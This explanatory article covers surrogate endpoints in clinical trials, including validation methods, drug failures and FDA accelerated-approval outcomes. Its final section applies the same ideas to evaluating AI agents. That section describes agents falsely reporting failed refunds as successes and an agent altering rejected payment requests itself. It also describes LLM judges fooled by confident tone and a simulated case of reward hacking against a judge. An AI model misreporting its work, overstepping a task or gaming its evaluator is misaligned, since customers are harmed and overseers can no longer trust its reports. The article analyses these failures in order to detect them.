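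These conditions work because the control group's average outcome can be turned into the treated group's in two steps. The first gives the control group the treated group's distribution of surrogate values. Dominance makes this a shift towards higher values, and under monotonicity such a shift can't make the average outcome worse. The second replaces the control group's outcomes at each surrogate value with those of treated patients, which are at least as good. The treated group's average outcome therefore can't be worse than the control group's.

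Both the toxic drug and the drug that changes who responds violate the third condition. Responders on the toxic drug have a higher risk of death than responders in the control arm. With the other drug, most responders are type A, who gain little from responding. This condition is the hardest to verify because checking it requires data on T in the treated arm, which a trial that relies on a surrogate may not have.

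The conditions for excluding the surrogate paradox are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate can violate them and still correctly indicate the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox* offers conditions that researchers can test using observed data alone. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) observes that passing these tests in one study rules out the paradox in the next only if the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome stays exactly the same in each arm, which is unlikely.

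Researchers have therefore recently tried to estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox in a new study instead of ruling it out. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses earlier trials to estimate how the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome varies, then uses that estimate to calculate the probability of the paradox in the next trial. Its simulations include settings with only ten earlier trials. The calculation depends on the new trial being similar to the earlier ones, so it may underestimate the risk for a drug with a new kind of side effect.

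Liu and colleagues instead prepare for the worst case. They look for a function g of the surrogate such that the treatment's effect on g(S) approximates its effect on T in the same patient. If Δ_T and Δ_g are those two effects, the usefulness of g is

R(g) = E[Δ_T²] − E[(Δ_T − Δ_g)²].

R(g) is the reduction in squared error from using the surrogate instead of ignoring it. It is zero if g ignores the surrogate and negative if using the surrogate increases the error. Its value depends on how each patient's results with treatment relate to their results without it, which no trial can observe. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest value of R(g) across a range of possible relationships consistent with the data, and choose the g for which this lowest value is highest.

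If the data cannot rule out that the surrogate is misleading, the method shrinks g towards zero and gives the surrogate little weight. It may therefore discard useful information from a surrogate that works well. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with trials in chronic kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months to stand in for the change after two years, which is a much smaller step than using kidney function to stand in for survival.

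### Four levels of outcome measure

Fleming and Powers rank outcome measures by how much is known about their connection to patients' lives.

| Level | Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive | Death; stroke; symptomatic bone fractures |
| 2 | Validated surrogate, for a specific disease and class of treatments | Blood pressure, for several classes of drug; HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, for damage to small blood vessels in type 2 diabetes |
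| 3 | Surrogate without validation but "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" | Large, lasting reductions in the amount of HIV in the blood, in some settings; large delays in tumour growth, in some cancers |
| 4 | Correlate that measures biological activity | CD4 immune cell counts in people with HIV; the blood protein PSA, for symptoms of or death from prostate cancer |

Level 1 and 2 measures are probably suitable as the main outcome of a definitive trial. Level 3 measures might support the FDA's accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on less certain evidence of benefit. Level 4 measures can help doctors diagnose a disease or judge a patient's prognosis, but Fleming and Powers advise against basing a definitive trial on them.

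Small changes in definition can move a measure from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In pneumonia trials, fever is at level 1 if it means the patient feels hot and has chills, but at level 4 if it means a high thermometer reading. Similarly, fractures are at level 1 if they cause symptoms and at level 4 if they only show up on a scan. The ranking also rates each surrogate for a particular outcome. HbA1c is at level 2 for damage to small blood vessels, but this doesn't make it a valid surrogate for heart attacks. Some drugs that improved laboratory values have raised the death rate.

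In principle, researchers could show by reasoning alone that a surrogate belongs at level 2, if they could show that it captures all the important ways a treatment helps or harms. Fleming and Powers think scientists rarely understand a disease and a drug well enough for this, so they regard a large collection of randomised trials as the most reliable evidence. They also cite a US Institute of Medicine report that evaluates surrogates in three steps. Researchers first check that the test measures the marker accurately. Since a marker can be measured accurately and still be a bad surrogate, they then examine how effects on the marker relate to effects on patients. Finally, they decide whether that evidence is good enough for the proposed use, and they must repeat this last step for each new use.

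### What trial teams should report

In July 2024, an international group published two checklists to make the use of surrogates easier to see. SPIRIT-Surrogate covers trial protocols, the plans written before a trial starts, and modifies nine items of an existing checklist. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) presents the checklist for published results, which has nine modified items and two new ones. The group chose the items through literature reviews, a survey with participants from 30 countries and a consensus meeting.

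Under the checklists, trial teams should state that their primary outcome is a surrogate, name the target outcome it replaces, and explain why they chose it and what evidence supports it. They should also describe how using a surrogate limits their conclusions. A trial that is too small or too short to measure the effect on survival may also miss rare or late harms. Manyara and colleagues therefore encourage teams to also record target outcomes, even when the trial is too small to draw conclusions from them, so that later studies can combine the data to test the surrogate.

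The checklists do not require changes to a trial's design, specify a validation method, or set a minimum strength of evidence. A team could follow them fully while using a level 4 measure, as long as it disclosed that.

Under one item, trial teams should report whether they told participants that the trial was using a surrogate. The group reviewed published trials and asked colleagues for a good example but found none, so it wrote its own with the help of patient representatives, adapting a passage from a published protocol.

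## How have surrogate endpoints misled medicine?

The best-known failure of a surrogate was discovered in 1989, the year Prentice published his criteria. Many heart attack survivors have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent sudden deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming report in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took such drugs for a use the FDA had not approved.

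### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), it enrolled heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

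The surrogate had already improved in every patient before the comparison began. This favoured the drugs because it excluded people whose arrhythmia had not responded. The investigators seem to have expected little harm. DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that the trial had a formal limit for stopping early for benefit but only an advisory one for harm.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
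|---|---|---|
| Deaths, preliminary count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| Final count: deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Final count: deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Final count: deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

In the preliminary count, after an average of ten months, patients on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to have died as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, there was one extra death for every 21 patients treated. At that rate, treating 100,000 similar patients would cause about 4,800 extra deaths in ten months, although people who took the drugs outside the trial may have had a different risk.

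The harm did not show up in nonfatal problems such as fainting, new heart attacks and heart failure, which occurred at similar rates in the drug and placebo groups. A doctor treating one patient would have found it even harder to notice, because patients with extra beats were already known to be at higher risk of sudden death. The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people. A dangerous new heart rhythm is an obvious possibility, but the drug group also had more deaths from shock after a fresh heart attack (11, against 3 in the placebo group).

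### Four reasons surrogates fail

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets gave four causal explanations for such failures. Fleming matched these explanations to cases, some better documented than others, in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

A marker may play no part in how a disease causes harm. It then predicts the outcome only because both depend on something else, and changing the marker does not change the outcome. Fleming gave the example of mothers with HIV, who pass the virus to their children more often when they have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. He said that raising a mother's CD4 count with the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count does not influence it. He cited no trial, so the example is more useful as an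 illustration than as evidence of an actual failure.

A surrogate can also mislead when a disease harms patients by several routes and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the marker. Some hospital patients carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria in the gut that can cause bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered counting a drug as successful if it cleared these bacteria from the gut. But bacteria on the skin, or gut bacteria too few to detect, could still infect the blood. This was a criticism of a proposed surrogate. Clear documented cases are hard to find because, when a marker improves and patients do not, researchers can seldom tell from the trial which other route was responsible.

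A surrogate endpoint can also make a useful drug look useless, either because the drug works by a route that bypasses the marker or because the marker is too crude to register the effect. The interferon trial described earlier is a documented case. According to Fleming, the researchers had been drawn to its laboratory measure, the killing of bacteria, because they did not want to give half of the children three placebo injections a week.

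Tumour shrinkage may also be a misleading surrogate for survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. DeMets and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 randomised trials in which the drugs' effects on tumour shrinkage and on survival had a correlation of only 0.57. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. DeMets and colleagues suggest that short-term tumour measurements miss much of the drugs' later effect.

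Finally, a treatment may affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Fleming put CAST in this category. Nobody had identified the mechanism, so the classification is by elimination, but it explains better than the other three why treated patients did worse than those on placebo.

A trial of the drug Epogen in patients with severe kidney disease shows the same problem. These patients have too few red blood cells, and Epogen raises their haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. The trial compared the standard dose with a higher dose meant to bring haematocrit up to normal. Within each group, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so researchers could expect at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher than on the standard dose. Fleming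 blamed off-target effects, probably including blood clots. Healthier patients may have reached higher haematocrit on either dose, which would explain the correlation within each group.

Some failures do not fit neatly under any one of the four reasons. DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women after menopause, in which the drug raised bone density in the spine by 35%. The denser bone was evidently no stronger, because spinal fractures did not fall (163 with fluoride, 136 with placebo) and other fractures were three times as common (72 against 24). In heart failure, the drug milrinone improved the heart's output, exercise tolerance and symptoms but increased deaths. Even a direct measure of how patients feel is therefore a poor substitute for survival.

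### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Higher HDL and lower LDL are both associated with a lower risk of heart disease. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) tested the drug in 15,067 patients. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib.

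After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But these patients had major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, at 1.25 times the rate of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19). The trial ended in December 2006. According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), the trial's safety board had told the manufacturer, Pfizer, a month earlier that there was no reason to stop.

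Barter and colleagues found signs of an off-target effect. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, lowered potassium and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Higher blood pressure may explain some of the deaths, although ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose most died less often than those whose pressure rose less. That comparison doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause, because the trial didn't randomise patients by how much their pressure rose and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that blocking the protein torcetrapib targets might itself be harmful.

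Evacetrapib, a later drug with the same target, makes that last possibility less likely. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues followed patients for a median of 26 months. Cardiovascular events occurred in 12.9% of those on evacetrapib and 12.8% of those on placebo, which suggests that the extra events with torcetrapib were specific to that drug. However, evacetrapib also improved cholesterol without any detectable benefit to patients, so the surrogate was unreliable even for a drug without torcetrapib's harm.

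Cholesterol's reputation as a surrogate came from other drugs. Fleming said that statins cut LDL by about 30% and that this reduction was related to survival. An analysis of 50 trials of older treatments, which cut LDL by about 10%, found fewer deaths from heart disease but more from other causes, and no overall effect on survival. Fleming used the term "bridging" for applying a surrogate that works for one kind of treatment to another kind. Torcetrapib showed that bridging can fail even when the surrogate has a long track record.

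### Rosiglitazone

Regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in the United States in 1999 and in Europe in 2000 because it lowered measures of blood sugar, including HbA1c, which reflects long-term levels. Diabetes damages the heart and blood vessels, so doctors could reasonably hope that the drug would also reduce heart problems. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) summarises the later evidence. The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients with type 2 diabetes for six years and counted hospital stays and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Together with pooled analyses of earlier trials, it showed that adding rosiglitazone to standard drugs did not lower cardiovascular risk and was associated with more hospital stays for heart failure. The drug left the European market in 2010.

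The evidence on heart attacks is weaker and remains in dispute. Ciani and colleagues describe only a "potential increase", whereas Fleming said in his talk that rosiglitazone and a related drug appeared to raise the risk of death, stroke and heart attack. RECORD could not easily settle the question because its main outcome combined many kinds of cardiovascular event, so a fall in one kind could hide a rise in another. The case against HbA1c as a surrogate for heart disease holds either way, because the hoped-for reduction in cardiovascular risk never appeared.

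Other attempts to lower blood sugar also caused harm. Troglitazone left the market because it caused serious liver damage, and in the ACCORD trial, an aggressive strategy targeting normal HbA1c increased deaths.

Yet blood sugar control does protect eyesight. DeMets describes a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes, followed for an average of six years, in which tight control reduced vision loss and the need for laser surgery. Early in the trial, however, tight control looked worse on a surrogate measured in the retina itself, the number of microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). An investigator who had relied on those early counts might have abandoned an effective treatment.

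### How often do surrogates mislead?

Famous failures don't show how often surrogates mislead. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported effects about 46% larger than trials that measured a final outcome that matters to patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 104%). The figure is a ratio of odds ratios, so if trials of the final outcome found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2, comparable surrogate trials would find about 1.75.

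The surrogate trials may have been right about what they measured. Survival depends on many things besides the treatment, so a drug will often change a laboratory value more than it changes the death rate. The mistake is to assume the two effects are the same size, and published reports gave readers little help in avoiding it. Of 107 surrogate trials from 2005 and 2006, only a third discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

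The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, provides a more direct record because drug makers must run *confirmatory trials* after approval to verify the benefit. More than 300 drugs have reached the market through the programme, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*.

Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and a drug may have a separate one for each use. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) tallied the outcomes of 167 such uses. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of longer survival in a more recent group. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) announced a study that used a broader definition of benefit.

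| What counts as success | Share of approvals | Approvals studied |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA converted the approval to a regular one | 61% | 167, granted 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) |
| A confirmatory trial showed a clinical benefit | 43% | 46, granted 2013–2017 (AACR) |
| A randomised trial showed longer survival | 30% | 90, granted 2012–2020 (Naci and colleagues) |

The 70% of uses not shown to prolong life include 33 of the 90 for which survival results were unknown, often because the trials had no control group or had not run long enough. Among the 57 uses with a known result, 27 (47%) prolonged life. A cancer drug can also be worthwhile without prolonging life, for example by relieving symptoms.

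The 61% overstates patient benefit. Naci and colleagues found that the FDA had converted 51 of the 90 approvals, 26 of them without evidence of longer survival. They also cite research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial, so a drug can count as confirmed on surrogate evidence alone.

The original evidence was often weak. Among the 133 approvals that the FDA had either converted or withdrawn, Tibau and colleagues found that 84% rested on the share of patients whose tumours responded. Two-thirds of the trials had no randomised comparison group, and the median trial had 130 patients. Approvals whose first trial scored low on a European scale of clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal compared with those whose first trial scored higher.

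These figures cover only approvals with a mandatory follow-up. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of the past two decades, which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use based on a surrogate endpoint. Regular approval does not automatically require the company to verify the benefit afterwards.

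### When the confirmatory trial fails or comes late

The lung cancer drug Zepzelca is the latest to fail a confirmatory trial. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, based on how often tumours shrank and how long the shrinkage lasted. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, which assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months with the combination and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. The company announced these results in June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September.

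Fewer patients had serious treatment-related side effects on Zepzelca alone (35%) than on chemotherapy (64%). Some patients might choose Zepzelca for that reason if survival were equal, but the medians are consistent with shorter survival on Zepzelca. The FDA also kept Zepzelca's approval as part of maintenance treatment because a separate trial supported that use.

The withdrawal came less than four months after the results, but by then doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for this use for six years. A late trial prolongs that exposure. In a quarter of the cases Tibau and colleagues examined, the confirmatory trial had not started when the FDA granted approval. Among approvals that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 7.3 years if no trial was under way at approval and 3.8 years if one was. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because nobody had produced the confirmatory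 data.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* gives a median of 2.2 years to regular approval for drugs that turned out to prolong life and 3.7 years for the others. The drugs still awaiting confirmation at any given time therefore probably include a disproportionate number of disappointing ones. Naci and colleagues estimate that 17% of the older Americans who received cancer drugs early through this programme took them for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew.

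A failed trial doesn't automatically end a drug's approval; the manufacturer or the FDA must act. The FDA has sometimes accepted less definitive evidence for full approval (Fortune, 2024). Congress has since given the agency more authority to withdraw drugs quickly when companies don't meet their commitments (Medical Xpress, 2024).

Delays also affect safety studies. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker run a further safety study. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that by autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

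### Surrogates that have served well

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is one of medicine's more successful surrogates. HIV causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, so a drug that suppresses the virus attacks the cause of the disease. Fleming considered viral load probably "a pretty reliable surrogate" for AIDS-related illness and death if the virus stays undetectable for a year and the patient's CD4 count is below 150, a sign of advanced disease. The surrogate would be more useful in healthier patients, because their illness or death may be many years away, but it is harder to establish that a lower viral load today means a longer life for them.

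Blood pressure has more evidence behind it as a surrogate, and using it lets researchers test a new blood-pressure drug without waiting for enough strokes to occur. But it predicts some outcomes better than others. DeMets and colleagues also warn that a surrogate's validity may not extend to another drug in the same class if that drug has side effects of its own. When someone asked Fleming whether evidence from drugs could support a health claim for a food, he said that he would ideally validate the marker separately for each class of treatment. He was more willing to apply the drug evidence to a food if both worked through the same mechanism.

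An analysis of 18 randomised trials supported using the recurrence of colon cancer after surgery as a surrogate for death. Treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence improved survival in proportion. But Fleming pointed out that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Recurrence comes so late on the way to death that measuring it instead saves researchers only a modest amount of time.

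Waiting for final outcomes can also harm patients, because those with a fatal disease may die before a trial ends. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to 90 uses of cancer drugs gave 178,708 older Americans a total of 76,164 extra years of life, or about five months each on average. Three drug uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 added no life and 4 appeared to shorten it. The estimate may be too low, since the researchers counted no gain for drugs without survival data.

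Early access also cost Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. A common threshold for good value in the United States is $100,000 to $150,000 per year. Naci and colleagues recalculated the cost as if early access had lasted at most 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. The cost per year of life gained fell to about $179,000, mainly because fewer patients would have spent years on drugs that did not prolong their lives.

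## Can surrogate validation be applied to agents?

Medicine's methods for validating surrogates are most useful for decisions about changing an agent, such as replacing its model or rewriting its prompt. They are much less useful for checking the outcome of a single task, such as whether a particular refund has arrived.

### One refund or a change to the agent

When a customer asks where her $80 is, the shop needs to know what happened in a single run. A doctor reading a diagnostic test has a similar problem and wants to know how likely the disease is, given the result. For an agent, the result is its claim of success, and the shop wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. This depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how it reports its failures. Let p be the share of tasks the agent completes and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports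 all its real successes, the share of its claims that are true is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With Advani's figures for the simulated companies, this gives about 93%. If the same agents took on harder work and completed only half of it, the share would fall to 74%, even with no change in how they reported failures.

When the shop considers a new model, prompt or tool, it needs to know whether the change will make more refunds arrive. This is a question about the effect of an intervention, as in a drug trial. The software equivalent is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or the changed one and compares the results.

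### More accepted requests, fewer refunds

A signal can be useful for judging single refunds and still mislead a shop that is choosing between two agents. In an invented example, each agent handles 100 refund requests, and the payment system accepts 80 of each agent's requests at the first attempt. The old agent asks customers whose requests were rejected to correct their details, which gets 10 more accepted. The new agent alters rejected requests itself, for instance by entering a bank account from an old order, and gets 19 more accepted.

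| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first attempt | 80 | 80 |
| Accepted after a rejection | 10 | 19 |
| Accepted in total | 90 | 99 |
| Share of accepted refunds that arrive | 95% | 84% |
| Refunds that arrive | 85.5 | 83.2 |

The new agent gets 9 more requests accepted but delivers about 2 fewer refunds. If 95% of the first 80 arrive with either agent, the whole drop comes from the rejected requests. The old agent delivered 9.5 refunds from those requests and the new agent about 7, because much of the money the new agent sent went to the wrong accounts or came back.

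This is the surrogate paradox. The new agent gets more requests accepted, but fewer customers get their money. Acceptance is still a fairly good sign that a single refund will arrive, since most accepted refunds do and no rejected ones do. It is a bad basis for choosing between the agents because the new agent's accepted requests are less likely to lead to refunds. If both agents report success whenever the payment system accepts a request, false reports rise from 4.5 per 100 requests with the old agent to 15.8 with the new one.

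A short test would favour the new agent. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the shop needs about 100 requests per agent to detect the rise in acceptance. Detecting the fall in arrivals takes about 3,800 requests per agent, and the shop must then wait up to 30 days for banks to return failed refunds.

### How completion signals can fail

Fleming and DeMets give four explanations for misleading surrogates, and each has a plausible counterpart in a refund agent, though the examples here are analogies, not findings.

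Ticking an item in the agent's task list does not issue a refund. Runs with more ticks may also have more successful refunds, because a capable agent produces both, but a prompt telling the agent to tick every item would not make more refunds succeed.

Refunds can also fail at several points, and a change may fix only one of them. A tool that corrects badly formatted requests will reduce rejections, but it does nothing about closed bank accounts. Some of the extra accepted requests will fail later, so completed refunds will rise by less than acceptances.

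Other changes help customers without affecting the signal. Suppose the old agent starts asking customers to confirm their bank details before it submits anything. Acceptance might stay at 90 per 100 requests while the share of accepted refunds that arrive rises from 95% to 99%, delivering 3.6 more refunds. A team that measured only acceptance would see no reason to keep the change.

Finally, a change can do harm that the signal doesn't measure. A tool that resends requests after a timeout may get more of them accepted but pay some customers twice. Even a count of customers who received their money wouldn't show the double payments, so the shop has to define the outcome as each customer receiving the right amount once.

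### Which changes can skip a live test?

Software teams often score a proposed change on a saved set of tasks before releasing it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, examines when such a score can replace an A/B test. Its running example is a customer support agent. A language model judges whether the agent's replies resolve customers' tickets correctly under company policy. The company cares about whether the ticket was truly resolved, without a handover to a human or another contact from the customer within seven days.

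For refunds, even that outcome could be measured too early. A credit can take 10 business days to appear, so a customer whose refund failed may have no reason to complain within the first week.

Teams usually validate their scores by checking that the judge agrees with human graders, or that it ranks different models the way people do. Schultzberg argues that neither check supports a decision to release a change. That decision requires trial-level surrogacy, meaning that the effects of changes on the score predict the effects of those changes on resolution.

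This can fail even if Prentice's condition holds. Suppose every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects resolution only through the score, so the condition holds within every change. A higher score improves resolution for a random half of the changes and worsens it for the other half. The strength of the link also varies, so that the total effect on resolution is always either +1 or −1. A 2-point rise in the score is then as likely to accompany a loss as a gain, so it doesn't help the team decide.

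A score can also be useful when it fails Prentice's condition. Suppose each change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but the score for any single conversation is noisy. The team could then read the effect on the outcome from the effect on the score. The condition would still fail, because knowing which version handled a conversation would help predict its outcome even when the score is known.

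The same logic applies to completion messages. A developer could check thousands of them against a database and find that most are true, but this would not show that an agent changed to produce more success messages also completes more tasks.

To establish trial-level surrogacy, a team needs a record of how each past change affected the score and how it performed in an A/B test. The new change must also belong to the same class as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Combining classes can create a correlation between score and outcome that exists in none of them. In one constructed example, the score has no predictive value within either of two classes (R² = 0), but the combined data have an R² of 0.81 because one class has both higher scores and better outcomes on average.

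In a simulation, Schultzberg fitted a release rule to combined data from two classes of changes, meant to resemble prompt edits (R² = 0.72) and model replacements (R² = 0.02). The rule was supposed to keep the share of released changes with no benefit below 5%. But in the second class, 10.6% of the changes it released had no benefit or did harm.

### How noise hides a useful score

A team's records can also make a good surrogate look useless. Both the score and the A/B test measure a change's effect with some error, which weakens the correlation between them. Schultzberg shows that with enough past changes, the observed R² approaches

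κ_S × κ_Y × R²,

where R² describes the true effects, and κ_S and κ_Y are the shares of the observed variation in each measure that are real. In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so κ_S is 0.8. For resolution, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so κ_Y is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the team might abandon a useful score.

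The remedy is to subtract the known error variance from each measure's observed variance before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones averaged 0.53. A corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17, so a single company's result would remain uncertain.

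The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They may be related if a developer uses the same transcripts to count an agent's success messages and to judge its actual success. In another simulation, where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.98.

### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns the estimated relationship into a rule with three possible decisions. If a change is very likely to help, the team ships it without an A/B test, and if it is very likely not to help, the team kills it. Everything else goes to an A/B test. The rule assumes that the effects on the score and on resolution follow a joint normal distribution. If higher scores tend to go with better outcomes, a change should ship when its measured effect on the score is at least

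s* = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) × A / Ω_SY.

In the support example, with effects in percentage points, the quantities are:

- μ_S = 0.5 and μ_Y = 0.05, the average effects of past changes on the score and on resolution
- Ω_SY = 0.465, the covariance between the true effects
- A = 5, the variance of the measured effects on the score, including noise
- v = 0.0468, the variance in the effect on resolution that remains once the effect on the score is known
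- z = 1.28, which limits the risk of shipping a change with no benefit to 10%

| Measured effect on the score | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| At least +2.94 points | Ship | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and +2.94 points | A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or lower | Kill | 6% |

At the shipping threshold, the predicted effect on resolution is 0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5), or about 0.28 points, where 0.093 is Ω_SY divided by A. The standard deviation around that prediction is 0.22 points, so there is a 10% chance that the change doesn't help. By the same calculation, a change that raises the score by 1 point has about a 33% chance of not helping.

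The threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect from clinical trials. Here the score is a fairly strong surrogate, but four out of five changes still need an A/B test. If R² were 0.3, fewer than 3% of changes would ship under the rule, and at 0.9, 27% would.

These numbers assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg also simulated teams that had to estimate it and wanted at most 5% of shipped changes to have no benefit. On average they stayed well below this limit, but 20% of teams with 100 past changes exceeded it, as did 6% of teams with 400. Hidden differences between changes were more dangerous. When one change in five followed a weaker relationship that the team could not identify, 26% of shipped changes had no benefit, although the limit was 10%.

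### A judge that treats two versions differently

The rule also depends on the judge being equally accurate for both versions of the agent. In Schultzberg's example, the judge passes 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. The new version gives a good reply 65% of the time and the old version 63%, so the true improvement is 2 points. If the judge is equally accurate for both, the measured gain would be 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

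Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because it dislikes their style. The two pass rates become

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

The 2-point improvement now looks like a 0.25-point loss. Adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Schultzberg proposes having people grade samples from both versions to estimate the judge's accuracy on each.

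The bias could also favour a worse agent. Advani's judges trusted confident closing messages too much, so a change that only makes an agent sound more certain could raise its score. Suppose both versions give good replies 65% of the time, but the new one's confident tone lowers the judge's chance of catching a bad reply from 95% to 85%. The score would rise by 0.10 × 35% = 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to ship the change under the rule above even though the replies are no better.

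### Why released changes need random audits

Once a team starts shipping changes that score above a threshold without A/B testing them, it no longer finds out whether those changes work. It still gets A/B results for changes with middling scores, but Schultzberg shows that scores above the threshold could stop predicting outcomes entirely without affecting any of the data the team still collects.

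The proposed remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes shipped under the rule. The tests run alongside the release, so they don't delay it, and random selection makes the sample representative of all shipped changes. Drug regulators similarly require confirmatory trials after accelerated approval, but those trials have often started late.

Partway through a simulation of reward hacking, the relationship changed so that each point of score gain beyond 2 lowered the expected effect on resolution by 0.08 points, as might happen if developers had begun to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Without audits, the simulated team kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those did not help, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs, while auditing 40% of shipped changes revealed it in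 96%, after a median of 3.5 rounds of releases.

An audit rate of 40% means seven or eight extra A/B tests per round, which is a lot for a system meant to avoid them. A lower rate would require fewer tests, but problems would take longer to detect. Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question.

### Two tests on old headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same articles between 2013 and 2015. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, the R² across 183 headline changes was only 0.023. To ship a change without an A/B test, the rule required a score increase of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change went to a test.

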